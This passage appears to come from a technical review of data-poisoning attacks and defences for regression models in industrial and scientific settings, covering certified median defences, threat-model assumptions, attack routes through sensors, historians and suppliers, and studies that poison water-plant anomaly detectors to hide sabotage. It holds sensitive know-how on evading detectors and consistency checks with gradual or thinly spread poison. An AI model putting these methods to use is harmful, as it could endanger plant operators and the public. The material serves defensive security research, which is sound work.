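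Suppose nine models estimate a viscosity as 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 11, 11, 13 and 14. The median is the fifth value, 10. An operator wants to know whether poisoning could push it above 12. Seven predictions are below 12, and the median stays there as long as at least five are. The attacker therefore has to change three models, which two poisoned records can't do. In general, with an odd number $T$ of models, of which $V$ predict no more than the limit, the median is safe against

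$$R=V-\left\lceil\frac T2\right\rceil$$

insertions or deletions, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here $R=7-5=2$. An overwritten record can count as two changes, because it amounts to deleting one record and inserting another.

This is a certified bound, meaning a proven limit on how far a prediction can move for a given number of poisoned records. It holds against every attack, even by someone who knows the data, the models and how the defender divided the records. It applies to a single prediction, whereas TRIM's theorem concerns an average over unknown records. The defence works with any kind of model, provided that the same training data always produce the same model.

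The formula is pessimistic because it assumes that one false record can make a model predict anything. If the defender can prove that each model needs at least two changes before its prediction exceeds 12, the attacker needs at least six changes to push three models' predictions above 12, so five changes can't push the median above it. Hammoudeh and Lowd proved this for deletions by retraining each model with each record left out in turn, but they had no efficient way to prove it for insertions. They also tried overlapping blocks, which give each model more data but let one record affect several models.

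In the tests, a prediction counted as certified if it was accurate and no attack of the stated size could make it inaccurate. Accurate meant within 15% of the true price for houses in Ames, Iowa, and within three years for life expectancy. The strongest version certified 50% of predictions on both datasets against changes to 1% of the training data, or about 26 records. Because this version combined overlapping blocks with the proofs about individual models, the 50% figure strictly covers only deletions, not inserted poison.

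A simpler method predicts the median target of the most similar training records, and the same counting argument applies to those records. It certified 30% of the Ames predictions against changes to 4% of the data. Its guarantee does cover insertions, but it was less accurate even without an attack, and on one dataset the block method certified 3.5 times as many predictions when the attack was very small.

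Using more blocks lets the defender withstand more poison, but leaves each model with less data to learn from. With the largest number of blocks that Hammoudeh and Lowd tried, the share of accurate predictions was up to 28% lower than when training on all the data, even without an attack.

The drawback would be much greater for small industrial datasets. If an attacker falsifies 27 of the plant's 270 laboratory values, the defender needs at least 55 models to guarantee anything, even if each falsified record stays in its original block. Each model would then have about five records to learn from.

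## What earlier studies assumed, and why

Whether a plant needs to withstand 27 false records out of 270 depends on who could get that many into its training data. Most studies of poisoned regression models assume an answer. They also make assumptions about what the attacker knows and wants, and about what the defender knows. All of these assumptions affect how dangerous poisoning looks.

### Attackers with a lot of access

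The attackers in the main studies differ a good deal:

| Attack | What the attacker knows | What the attack changes | Most poison tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues, optimised | training data, features, algorithm, fitted weights | features and targets of added records | 20% |
| Jagielski and colleagues, StatP | feature means and covariance, answers to queries | features and targets of added records | 20% |
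| Li and colleagues | training data and algorithm | one added record, or one structured change to the feature table | one record, or the whole table |
| Müller and colleagues, Flip | substitute data, range of believable targets | targets only | about 9% |
| Carnerero-Cano and colleagues | everything except the defence | features and targets | 45% |

Most of these attackers can set features and targets to any value within the range of the clean data. In a real plant, someone who has tampered with one thermometer controls one column and cannot change the readings from the other instruments. Li and colleagues' attack comes closest to this, since the changes it can make to the feature table include rewriting a single feature. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues distinguish attackers who control targets, features or both, but they study only attackers who control both because that case is the most general.

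Jagielski and colleagues give two reasons for stopping at a poisoning rate of 20%. In crowdsourcing and network monitoring, an attacker can realistically control only a small share of the participants or packets. At higher rates, they argue, nobody could expect to learn an accurate model. The first reason arguably rules out 20% as well, since 200 people would have to be malicious in a crowdsourced study where 1,000 people contribute equally.

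### What practitioners say about access

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who work with AI how much access outsiders have to their systems. They recruited participants from April to July 2023 through personal contacts, Twitter, LinkedIn and Slack groups for machine-learning engineers. They did not pay participants or send the questionnaire to people who said they only used tools like ChatGPT. About 73% of the participants had at least two years' experience with AI, and just over half had models in production. Roughly two thirds lived in Europe or North America.

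The anonymous questionnaire had 43 questions, and 201 people answered all of them. Participants with several projects chose one to describe. They said whether its training data, model parameters, test data and outputs were accessible to third parties, under access control, or not accessible. They also estimated how much of the training data came from public sources such as the internet.

6.6% of respondents said that third parties could access their training data, 71.6% said they could not, and 21.8% reported access control or didn't answer. Only 1.8% gave outsiders access to the training data, parameters, queries and outputs together, which is roughly what a full-knowledge attacker has.

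StatP needs less access, but it needs one query per poisoned record, or about 117 for a 20% poisoning rate on the house-price data. Of the participants, 39.5% let outsiders query their model. About 16% allowed fewer than 100 queries in total, and a similar share set no limit.

An attacker who can't access a company's dataset may still be able to tamper with the public sources it draws on. Among participants whose training data was inaccessible, 47.1% used no public data, but 17.4% took more than half of their data from public sources. Grosse and colleagues therefore used the public share as a rough measure of how much an attacker could alter, and compared it with 17 poisoning papers. Sixteen of these came from the survey by Cinà and colleagues, which mostly covers image classifiers.

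| Share of training data | Papers that alter this share | Participants who take this share from public sources |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.3% |
| Under 10% | 1 | 20.4% |
| 10–30% | 13 | under 10.7% |
| Over 30% | 3 | under 30.3% |

(Another 20.7% didn't answer. The last two figures are estimates, because the answer options didn't match these ranges.)

Grosse and colleagues conclude that many papers study a setting that is rare in practice, since companies tend to take either a lot of public data or none. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because an attack that alters 10% of the data is possible wherever an attacker can reach at least 10%, including at companies that take a lot of public data. By subtraction, about 29% of participants took a tenth or more of their data from public sources or didn't know how much they took. The published questionnaire also has no option between 15%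 and 25%, which may understate the number of companies in the middle range. But few attackers could alter all of a company's public data, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than an estimate.

The survey is also a poor guide to industrial regression. It covers AI of every kind and doesn't break down access by industry. A dishonest laboratory analyst would not count as a third party, and a plant with hacked sensors could honestly report that outsiders have no access to its training data. "Accessible" might also mean readable but not writable, as with the warfarin data, which anyone could download but only contributors could add to. Grosse and colleagues put the margin of error at about 6%, which would be right for a random sample, but the respondents were volunteers. They acknowledge that the real threat may be greater than the answers suggest.

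Still, the survey answers give some reason to doubt the most dramatic results. Jagielski and colleagues' largest errors came from the house-price data, which had fewer than two training records per feature. In the survey, one of the two most common dataset sizes was 10 to 100 features with at least 100,000 records. With that many records per feature, a single false record would usually have very little leverage.

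### Careless attackers and well-informed defenders

Many studies give attackers too much access but also assume they are careless. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues object that earlier work on regression assumes an attacker who wants only to do as much damage as possible. The objection is fair to most of the literature, but not all of the seven papers they cite for it fit. One presents DUTI, which is a defence, and another presents Li and colleagues' attack, which targets a single coefficient.

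Secrecy matters more in poisoning than in many other attacks. Stealing files or knocking a website offline often does its damage before anyone can respond. A poisoner has to wait for the victim to train and use the model, and a victim who notices the poisoning in time can discard the training set. Many victims have someone who might notice, since 37.8% of participants in Grosse and colleagues' survey worked with experts on the subject of their data.

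Most studies also let the attacker act only once, on a fixed dataset. Jagielski and colleagues argue that regular retraining makes poisoning easier, but their own attacks poison a single training set. Suppose the plant's analyst falsifies all 27 laboratory values over nine days. The plant retrains on the last 90 days of data, so those values drop out about three months later. To keep the effect going, the analyst has to falsify about one value in ten indefinitely, which gives colleagues many more chances to notice. But the analyst can also see how the estimates respond and adjust the false values, so it isn't clear whether the usual assumption makes poisoning look more or less dangerous than it is.

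Research on models that learn a sequence of tasks has started to deal with timing. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) considers an attacker who can reach the data for only one task and can't access the model, and calls this the simplest and most realistic scenario. For regression, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues split their data at random because, they explain, a split by date would make it hard to tell the effect of the poison from ordinary drift. The random split makes the experiment cleaner, but a soft sensor has to handle poisoning and drift at once.

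Earlier studies often assume that defenders know things no real defender would. The original test of TRIM assumed a known poisoning rate, and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues object that Sever and Proda also assume one. Müller and colleagues propose that a defence shouldn't depend much on guessing the rate correctly, and shouldn't make the model worse if there is no poison. The second requirement matters because most training sets probably contain no deliberate poison, so a defence that always discards 20% of the records would mostly discard unpoisoned ones.

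DUTI's assumption that the defender has a few trusted measurements is less far-fetched. In the practitioner survey, only 18% of respondents either took more than half of their training data from public sources or didn't know the share, so Grosse and colleagues suggest that many defenders could rely on having mostly clean data. They add that this may be poor security design, and private data does not protect against an insider.

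These assumptions bias the results in different directions. Studies exaggerate the danger when they let the attacker see the whole training set and control a fifth of the records. They make defences look better than they are when they assume a careless attacker or tell the defender how many records to discard. The original test of TRIM did all of these things, and there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel out.

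### Where the assumptions came from

Many of these assumptions follow from the mathematics. An attacker can calculate exactly how each false value changes a linear model's fit, but only if they know the training data and the loss function. Once the gradient is available, it is natural to use it to change every feature and the target. Damage is also easy to express as a formula, whereas researchers don't agree on how to measure the risk of detection. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues add that an attack can be too hard to optimise if it must satisfy the exact rules of a particular defence.

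Other assumptions came from research on classifiers, on which Jagielski and colleagues based their threat model and first attack. Their argument about poisoning rates relies on examples from crowdsourcing and network traffic, which have little relevance to a refinery where one person may enter every laboratory value.

Researchers also want to compare their results with those of earlier studies. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues cite earlier studies as part of their reason for several choices, including indiscriminate attacks and control of both features and targets. This is sensible, because nobody can tell whether a new attack is better if it also assumes a different attacker. But it means researchers can keep making an assumption after the original reason for it no longer applies.

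The available data probably influenced these assumptions too. Müller and colleagues took 15 of their 26 datasets from one public repository, eight from another and three from Jagielski and colleagues. Public tables like these often don't record which person or instrument supplied each row, so it's easier to add poison at random than to simulate one bad sensor. The researchers also know exactly how much poison they added, which makes it tempting to give the defence that number.

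Work on classifiers still has similar gaps. Khan and Abusaqer (September 2026) left three topics for future work: partial knowledge, limited control of the training pipeline, and checks on the data.

### Does the worst case cover everything else?

There is a good argument for studying unrealistically strong attackers: a system that survives the strongest attacker will also survive the weaker ones. Suppose a weak attacker can choose from a set of changes $S$, and a strong attacker can choose from a larger set $S'$ that contains all of $S$. For any training procedure $T$,

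$$\max_{P\in S}\ \mathrm{damage}(T,P)\ \le\ \max_{P\in S'}\ \mathrm{damage}(T,P)$$

where $P$ is the attacker's choice of changes. A defender who can limit the right-hand side doesn't need to know who the attacker is. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) uses this kind of reasoning. Its most general attacker knows everything and can replace training records with anything, so attacks that change only features or only targets are special cases.

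The argument also covers attackers who learn more than the defender expected. In their shorter overview, Cinà and colleagues warn that a defender should treat an attacker's ignorance of the defence only as extra protection. Employees change jobs and documents leak, so a defence that depends on secrecy may not work for long.

This is a strong argument for worst-case analysis, but the inequality holds only if the training procedure $T$ is the same on both sides. Many studies find the most damaging records for an undefended model and then test a defence against those records. A defence changes $T$, so the worst attack may change too.

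A defence can look perfect if it is tested only against the stronger of two attacks, as the earlier example of five records on a line shows. Without a defence, adding (2, −1) raises the MSE on the clean records to 0.1875, while adding (2, 0) raises it only to about 0.047. Suppose the defender rejects any new record whose target is more than 1 away from the old model's prediction, which is 1 at a feature value of 2. The defender then rejects (2, −1), which does no damage, but accepts (2, 0), which does as much damage as before.

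The attacker can make up for the smaller errors with more records. Five copies of (2, 0) do exactly as much damage as one copy of (2, −1), and four records are enough if two of them are at (−2, 0) instead. But the poisoning rate then has to rise from 17% to at least 44%.

Results on real data support the same conclusion, though less conclusively. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found that stealthier attacks did less damage to undefended models, but that most defences increased the error under the stealthiest attacks. However, they measured defence gain, which is the percentage by which a defence reduces the error. If one attack raises the error from 1 to 5 and a defence with a gain of 60% lowers it to 2, the final error is still higher than if a stealthier attack raises it to 1.5 and a defence increases it to 1.8. Negative gains therefore show that a defence has failed, but not that the stealthy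 attack does more harm overall.

The inequality also holds only if one attacker's options include all of the other's, which is often not the case. An attacker who can replace 2% of the records with anything and one who can slightly alter 45% of them can each do things the other can't, so surviving one doesn't guarantee surviving the other.

Worst cases are still worth studying, but they should be worst cases for the defended model, which means using adaptive attacks. These can be very effective against classifiers. According to Cinà and colleagues, Koh and colleagues got past defences that look for outliers by placing several poisoned records close together. But in their shorter overview, Cinà and colleagues say there are so few adaptive poisoning attacks that researchers know little about the limits of existing defences. The attack by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues isn't adaptive, so an attacker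 who knew the defence could probably do more damage than they report.

### Two requests that conflict

For several years, survey authors have called for more realistic assumptions about attackers. Cinà and colleagues list impractical threat models first among the open problems in their shorter overview, and cite attacks that need control of the entire training set. In their longer survey, they advise researchers to limit what the attacker knows and how much of the data the attacker controls, to make attacks harder to detect, and to test them on real applications with a defender who responds. Grosse and colleagues want more work on attackers who can alter less than 10% of the training data.

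The fewer records an attacker controls, the larger and more conspicuous the errors in them must be. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues consider small errors in many records realistic because one flaw can expose many identical sensors, while Cinà and colleagues consider it more realistic that an attacker controls only a small share of the data. Both could be right about different victims. A doctor who contributes to a shared warfarin dataset controls a small part of it, but someone who has broken into a plant's database may control nearly all of the records.

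## How attackers can reach training data in industry and science

A plant's data pass through several systems and people before a model learns from them. A thermometer sends its reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small computer that opens valves and starts pumps. The PLC passes the reading on to the control room, where a database called a historian stores it. Laboratory results arrive separately, and some companies add data from suppliers or public sources. Someone then chooses which records go into the next round of training. An attacker could interfere at any of these points, but what they could change would vary considerably between them.

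### From the instrument to the training set

Sensors are often the easiest part of an industrial system to reach, because they may be spread over a large site. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, assume that an outsider can tamper with a sensor or its signal but can't get into the guarded network between the programmable logic controller and the control room. They consider this much more realistic than an attacker who controls the internal network. Encryption doesn't fully solve the problem, because someone can change what a sensor measures by disturbing its surroundings, and the sensor will then encrypt a false reading (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022, *Online Poisoning Attacks Against Data-Driven Predictive Control*).

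An attacker with access to one sensor can falsify its feature in every record collected while that access lasts. The poisoning rate, which is the share of records altered, would then be close to 100% even though most of the values in the data are unaltered. Such an attack may also have no effect. If a thermometer always reads two degrees too high, a linear model with a constant term learns a different constant and makes the same predictions. The predictions become wrong if the error changes after training, for example because the attacker stops or a technician recalibrates the thermometer.

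Someone with write access to the plant's data historian could alter past readings from every instrument, and the laboratory results too if the plant stores them there. Changing old records doesn't disturb the plant, whereas a false reading from a live sensor can make the controllers react. A dishonest laboratory analyst could enter false results without breaking into any system.

Attackers can also reach training data through suppliers, since a plant may depend on outside companies for its instruments, calibration, software or weather data. Digital Watch's *NSA warns of AI supply chain risks in new cybersecurity guidance* reports that a joint information sheet involving the US National Security Agency (NSA) includes training data and third-party services in the AI supply chain, and lists poisoning among the risks to data. Shared datasets, such as the warfarin consortium's, add contributors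 whom the model's owner may never have met. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025) notes that external datasets can be crowdsourced or carefully curated. A stranger can add false records more easily to a crowdsourced dataset.

The retraining schedule matters too, because an attacker who doesn't know it has to keep the falsification going for longer.

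Attackers have reached industrial systems. The Stuxnet malware sabotaged nuclear centrifuges in Iran. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (Song and Wang, 2025) mentions coordinated attacks on three Ukrainian power companies in 2015 and an attack in 2018 on a major US provider of electricity-demand forecasts. The paper cites these incidents as evidence that power systems are at risk, but doesn't say that the attackers altered any training data. The harm that intruders could do to a regression model is known only from experiments, and for several of the routes above it is conjecture.

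NSA (2025) and its partner agencies named three main areas of risk to AI data: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift (gradual change in the data). In December 2025, agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA, 2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency on using AI in the equipment that runs physical processes. CISA's list of risks includes process models that drift over time and AI that bypasses safety processes. ClearanceJobs reports that the guidance follows the Purdue Model, which arranges a plant's devices and networks in layers. Training data usually travel up through these layers, so an attacker who breaks into any layer could corrupt the data.

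Drift and poisoning are hard to separate in practice because the retraining that corrects drift can also let in false data. A defender who excludes unusual readings from retraining is safer from poisoning, but the model gets steadily worse as conditions change.

### One dishonest sensor in a water plant

The most detailed experiments on industrial data concern attack detectors, which are neural networks that learn how a plant's sensors normally behave and raise an alarm when the readings deviate from that behaviour. The detectors in these studies are autoencoders, which compress a short stretch of readings and then reconstruct it. Training minimises the squared difference between the reconstructed and actual values, so an autoencoder is in effect a regression model whose targets are its own inputs.

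The detector raises an alarm if

$$\min_k\ \max_j\ \left|\hat x_{kj}-x_{kj}\right|>\tau$$

where $x_{kj}$ is the reading of sensor $j$ at time $k$, $\hat x_{kj}$ is the reconstruction, and $\tau$ is a threshold. At every moment in a short window, at least one sensor must be off by more than $\tau$. A brief spike therefore doesn't set off the alarm.

The attacker in these studies wants to sabotage the plant later without triggering an alarm. For example, a tank overflows if its level sensor reports that it is nearly empty. A detector would normally flag the false reading, so the attacker first falsifies the sensor's readings gradually, and the detector learns to accept them as it retrains. This is a targeted attack, since the detector must still handle ordinary data correctly.

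The attacker has full knowledge of the detector, but in the main tests they control only one sensor, and the controller and the detector both see the same false value. The detector also retrains only on readings that raised no alarm, so every step of the poisoning has to avoid triggering one.

All the studies use recordings from SWaT, a scaled-down water treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. The recordings contain 51 sensor and equipment readings per second from seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 staged attacks.

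Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, found that the detectors resisted poisoning well. They tried to use poisoning to hide ten of the staged attacks, but none of the ten could be hidden at full size. When they scaled the attacks down, four went undetected. The false readings in these four had a magnitude of 0.35 to 0.55, on a scale where normal readings run from 0 to 1. One of the four is weak evidence that poisoning works, because the detector missed it even without poisoning. The other three stopped working when Kravchik and Shabtai gave the detector two more related signals. A detector is more likely to flag a false water level if it also receives data on the inflow, the valve and the pump.

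The 2021 paper reached nearly the opposite conclusion with the same plant and kind of detector. It covers seven attacks on water-level sensors, each with four settings for how many time steps the detector looks at together. A simple method, which moves the false readings towards the planned attack in steps, hid the attack in 25 of the 28 combinations, and a gradient method hid it in 20. The attacker needed between 1 and 39 falsified stretches of data.

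The way the researchers constructed the attacks is a likelier explanation for the difference than the number of signals. In two of the attacks, both detectors received the same four signals, yet the 2020 attempts failed even at a magnitude of 0.25 and the 2021 attempts succeeded at 1.0. In 2020 the researchers used the recorded attacks, in which most false readings lay far outside the normal range. One reached 1.814 on a scale where the highest training value was 1. In 2021 they rebuilt the attacks by changing normal data, because the recordings don't include the true water levels. They also rescaled the data and trained the detector to a lower error. The 2021 paper doesn't cite the 2020 one or explain the difference. Both papers used recordings, and nobody tried either version on the running plant.

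The attacks' success depended heavily on the alarm threshold. Most of the successful attacks in 2021 were tested at a threshold of 0.2, a fifth of the normal range. Kravchik and colleagues found that they could lower it to 0.05 without causing false alarms on the SWaT data, and many of the attacks they tested at 0.1 failed. Some of the weakness they found therefore came from setting the threshold too high.

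Large attacks could also require a lot of false data. In tests on artificial signals, one attack needed 106 falsified stretches, each a tenth as long as the original training set. If the defender kept all the data, 91% of it would be false. An attacker with unlimited time could make the detector accept almost anything, but in a real plant ordinary drift would undo some of the poisoning and an operator might notice the rest.

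### Less knowledge, and a plant that reacts

In *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, a longer version of the work, Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) tested whether poison still works when the attacker is wrong about how the detector was trained. They calculated poison for a network trained with one optimisation method and used it on networks trained with two others. The text reports success rates of 40% and 28%, but these seem too low. The results table has 30 combinations of settings, and the poison worked on the original network in 16 of them. Of those 16, it also worked in 13 with one of the other methods and in 9 with the second, which is 81% and 56%. The text gives twice as many combinations and original successes, probably because it counts each once for each new method.

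Poison calculated for an autoencoder failed in all 70 tests against a different type of network. It reduced that network's residuals by a similar amount, but not enough to hide the attack. Keeping the type of detector secret would therefore have helped here.

Kravchik and colleagues also attacked a simulated chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard benchmark in control engineering. It has 41 measurements and 20 controllers. They aimed to force a shutdown by falsifying one sensor, without triggering an alarm early enough for operators to react.

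In the simulation, unlike in recorded data, the controllers respond to a false sensor reading, which changes the true temperatures, flows and levels. The poison may then set off an alarm through another sensor, or shut the plant down before the detector has learned anything. To deal with this, the researchers trained further models on simulated runs to predict how the plant would respond.

Poisoning succeeded in all four scenarios, with 4 to 11 falsified stretches. The four attacks caused 276, 349, 73 and 133 alerts without poisoning. After poisoning, three caused none and the other caused 71, all immediately before the shutdown.

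An outsider would find this much harder than the researchers did, since they knew the detector completely and could run the simulated plant as often as they liked. They chose a simulation partly because the study needed hundreds or thousands of experiments. An attacker who practised on a real plant would presumably cause some unexplained disturbances before the actual attack.

Adding a second detector that looks at a different length of time made poisoning harder. On artificial signals, hiding an attack of magnitude 0.5 took eight falsified stretches of signal against one detector alone and five against the other. With both detectors running, so that either could raise the alarm, it took 62.

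These results don't apply directly to soft sensors. A detector's inputs are also its targets, so one falsified sensor reading corrupts both. A soft sensor's target comes from the laboratory, and someone who tampers with a thermometer can't change it. The unaltered laboratory values would limit what the model learns from the false temperatures. But a soft sensor may not have an alarm that keeps strange readings out of its training data.

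### Electricity demand

Power companies forecast demand from past demand, temperature and the calendar. If an attacker makes the forecast too high, the company wastes fuel and money, and if it is too low, the grid may run short of power.

*Data Poisoning* (Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2024) reviews attacks on models that power grids use. In one study it covers, Liang and colleagues altered the load data, the temperature data or both before training. The forecasts were vulnerable in all three cases, even with attack detectors in place. In another study, by Qureshi and colleagues, several participants trained a shared forecasting model without pooling their data, and the compromised participants sent false model updates instead of false records.

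Agah and colleagues conclude that poisoning has received less attention than evasion, and they attribute this to an assumption that training is secure. However, the papers they discuss hardly show a gap, with nine on evasion and eight on poisoning. The gap may be clearer in work on defences, which fewer of the poisoning papers than the evasion papers propose.

Temperature data could be easy for attackers to tamper with, because forecasting software often fetches them from an outside weather service. In an evasion study that Agah and colleagues cite, a temperature error of as little as one degree could cause a large forecast error. The weather service might also supply the temperatures for the next round of training.

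Song and Wang tested much higher poisoning rates than most studies. They trained a linear model on hourly loads in New England from 2013 and 2014, and tested it on 2015. Before training, they randomly chose up to 80% of the loads and raised or lowered each by a random percentage. With no attack, the average forecast error was about 4.1% for both ordinary regression and their own robust method. They report the errors under attack only as graphs, but the approximate effect on ordinary regression is easy to calculate.

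A least-squares forecast is a weighted sum of the training loads. If an attacker raises a randomly chosen share $k$ of the loads by an average of $p$, the forecasts therefore rise on average by

$$k\times p$$

Raising 30% of the loads by 20% makes the forecasts about 6% too high, which is larger than the model's normal error. The two years of data contain 17,520 hourly loads, so this attack changes more than 5,000 of them. An attacker who controls only 2% of the loads, about 350, would have to quadruple them to get the same result. Those changes would stand out on any graph, while a 20% increase could be mistaken for higher demand on a cold evening.

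Song and Wang's defence works best against the second attacker. Once a record's residual passes a threshold, its influence on the fit is inversely proportional to the cube of the residual, so doubling the residual cuts the influence to an eighth. Records with residuals below the threshold keep their full influence.

They report that the method made forecasts much more robust, but the test was lenient in one respect. The false loads differed from the true ones by varying percentages, so they didn't form a consistent alternative pattern. If an attacker raised 80% of the loads by exactly 20%, the unaltered records would look like the outliers.

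### Controllers that use recent data directly

Some controllers work without a conventional model of the machine they control. They predict the effect of each possible action from stored records of past inputs and outputs, together with the latest readings. Yu and colleagues attacked a controller of this kind on a simulated drone meant to fly in a circle. The attacker knew all the controller's settings and could make limited changes to the latest six readings of the drone's position and orientation, which covered about a quarter of a second.

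The calculated changes pushed the drone more than ten times as far off its path as random changes did. A simpler system of two masses on springs was less sensitive. Engineers often test controllers with random noise, which would have missed most of the danger here.

Yu and colleagues call this online poisoning, but in regression terms it is closer to evasion, because the attack changes only the live readings and not the stored records. They chose live readings because engineers can check stored data more thoroughly before using it. This suggests that poisoning the stored data would be harder, but the effect would also last longer, because the controller would consult the false records for every decision.

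### Shared scientific data

In the physical sciences, an attacker's opportunities depend largely on how researchers assemble their datasets. Except for one case of fraud, the claims below about weather, materials and chemistry are inferences from how those datasets are assembled.

Weather models that learn from data usually train on reanalyses, which are reconstructions of past weather. Forecasting centres make them by combining observations from ground stations, balloons, aircraft and satellites with a physical model of the atmosphere. The centres compare each observation with its neighbours and with a short-range forecast, and reject those that don't fit, so false readings from one thermometer should have very little effect. False readings from a satellite that covers most of the globe would have more, and someone who could edit the finished reanalysis would bypass the checks.

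Materials databases often contain properties calculated from quantum mechanics. A few groups run many of these calculations, so an outsider has little chance to insert a record, but changing a setting or conversion factor at one of those groups could affect thousands of records in the same way. The error would be hard to find by looking for outliers, though recalculating a small sample with different software would probably reveal it.

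Chemistry looks more exposed because curators copy measured values from published papers, and many compounds have only one measurement, from one laboratory. If such a compound is unlike the others in the database, its record also has high leverage. A dishonest author could falsify both the features and the target, and peer reviewers rarely repeat the experiment.

False data have entered the scientific record in this way. In 2010 the journal Acta Crystallographica Section E announced that it would retract at least 70 crystal structures. The authors had taken genuine measurements and changed some of the atoms, so that one real experiment appeared to describe several new compounds. Tests of whether the structures were physically plausible helped expose them. The authors presumably wanted publications, and there's no sign that they meant to mislead a regression model, but a model trained on those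 structures would still have learned from them.

### What physics and repetition can rule out

False data about a physical process have to agree with the rest of the data, and conservation laws make some of that agreement exact. Water that flows into a tank must either flow out or raise the level. For a tank with floor area $A$, inflow $Q_{in}$ and outflow $Q_{out}$, the quantity

$$r=Q_{in}-Q_{out}-A\,\frac{\Delta h}{\Delta t}$$

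should be zero, where $\Delta h$ is the change in level over a time $\Delta t$. Suppose the floor area is 2 m², the inflow is 10 m³ an hour and the outflow is 8 m³. The level must rise by 1 m an hour. If a false sensor reports a constant level, $r$ is 2 m³ an hour, and the engineer knows that one of the three instruments is wrong.

To hide this, the attacker would have to falsify a flow meter as well. They could also choose false readings that leave $r$ at zero. For example, a sensor that always reads 10 cm too high still gives the correct change in level. Because real meters are never exact, an engineer also has to tolerate small values of $r$, so small falsifications can go undetected.

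Another level sensor would reveal the constant error because its readings would disagree with the first sensor's, and a third would help show which one is wrong. But Kravchik and colleagues warn that redundant sensors protect against faults, not targeted attacks, because they are usually in the same place, have the same protection and often come from the same supply chain. A different kind of instrument from a different maker would be better, as would occasional measurements by hand.

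Laboratory results have fewer exact constraints, so repeat measurements matter more. Suppose an analyst has falsified 27 of a plant's 270 laboratory values. If an engineer sends 20 randomly chosen stored samples to a second laboratory, there is an 89% chance that at least one of them has a falsified value. If only three values are false, the chance is 21%.

Spot checks are good at catching an attacker who changes many records, if each error is larger than the normal disagreement between laboratories. They are less likely to catch an attacker who makes only a few large changes, and they fail if the attacker also controls the comparison, for instance when the analyst who altered a result also repeats the test.

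### Do shared flaws make it cheap to corrupt many devices?

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues defend their high poisoning rates by arguing that companies buy sensors and industrial equipment from only a few suppliers, so an attacker can easily corrupt many identical devices through a shared flaw. They offer no measurements to support this.

Attackers can clearly gain access to cheap networked devices. In 2016 the Mirai malware took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and similar devices by trying a short list of factory passwords. Once the attackers had written the program, each additional device took almost no extra effort. Access to industrial sensors is less certain, because some have no software to attack and others are on networks that an outsider must first get into.

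Attackers also need to understand the process, as well as gain access to the sensors. Forty identical thermometers in a refinery measure forty different temperatures, and the false values have to be consistent with one another and with the flows and pressures. A security flaw shared by all the thermometers doesn't help with this. However, an attacker who uses the flaw to control all the related sensors can make their readings agree, which weakens the checks that would stop an attacker who controlled only one.

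The shared-device argument supports assuming high poisoning rates for large fleets of electricity meters, but much less so for a refinery with one laboratory. At the refinery, a flaw in one make of thermometer gives access to some features of a soft sensor, but not to the laboratory values that serve as targets. In demand forecasting, the meters record the target itself. If one company made 45% of the meters and the forecaster trained on each household's readings, a single flaw could expose 45% of the targets, which matches the highest poisoning rate that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested.

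### Who could alter what

The amounts below are upper limits on access. An attacker who wants to avoid discovery would often change much less.

| Attacker | What they can alter | How much | What they probably know | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider who controls one sensor | one feature; also a target if the model predicts that sensor | every new record while access lasts | that sensor's past readings; perhaps little about the model | experiments on plant recordings and a simulated plant, with full knowledge of the detector |
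| Outsider who exploits a flaw in one make of device | readings from all devices of that make | possibly a large share of features, or of targets if the devices are meters | how the device works; not necessarily the process | mass break-ins to consumer devices; conjecture for industrial sensors |
| Laboratory analyst | targets | every result they enter | the process and the plausible values; perhaps not the model | conjecture |
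| Intruder with write access to the historian | stored features, and targets if the plant keeps them there | nearly all records, including old ones | the plant's data; perhaps not the model | documented break-ins at power companies; conjecture for training data |
| Data supplier, or someone who has broken into one | whatever the supplier provides, such as temperatures or loads | up to all data from that source | its own data; the model too if it also makes the forecasts | a documented attack on a forecasting provider; experiments with falsified loads |
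| Laboratory that contributes to a shared dataset | features and targets of its own records | about 2–5% in the warfarin data | the whole dataset if it is public | experiments; documented scientific fraud without a model as its target |
| Stranger who adds to a public repository | features and targets of new records | depends on the curators and on how much of the data the victim uses | whatever is public | conjecture |
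| Engineer who trains the model | everything | everything | the data, the model and the defences | conjecture |

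## Attacks that trade damage for a lower risk of detection

An attacker who can alter many records can keep each false value close to the truth. In the toy data, where five records lie on a line with a slope of 0.5, one false record at a feature value of 2 with a residual of −2 lowers the prediction there by 0.75. The attacker gets exactly the same fitted line from $k$ identical records at that feature value if each has a residual of size

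$$e=0.75\left(1+\frac{1}{0.6\,k}\right)=0.75+\frac{1.25}{k}$$

where 0.6 is the leverage of one such record.

| False records | Poisoning rate | Error in each | Errors added together | Residual of each after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 29% | 1.375 | 2.75 | 0.625 |
| 5 | 50% | 1.0 | 5.0 | 0.25 |

An attacker who spreads the attack over more records must falsify more in total, and each false record must still be wrong by at least 0.75, the error the attacker wants to cause. But the false records soon stop standing out. The honest record at the same feature value has a residual of 0.75 after the attack, so it fits worse than the false records when there are two or more of them.

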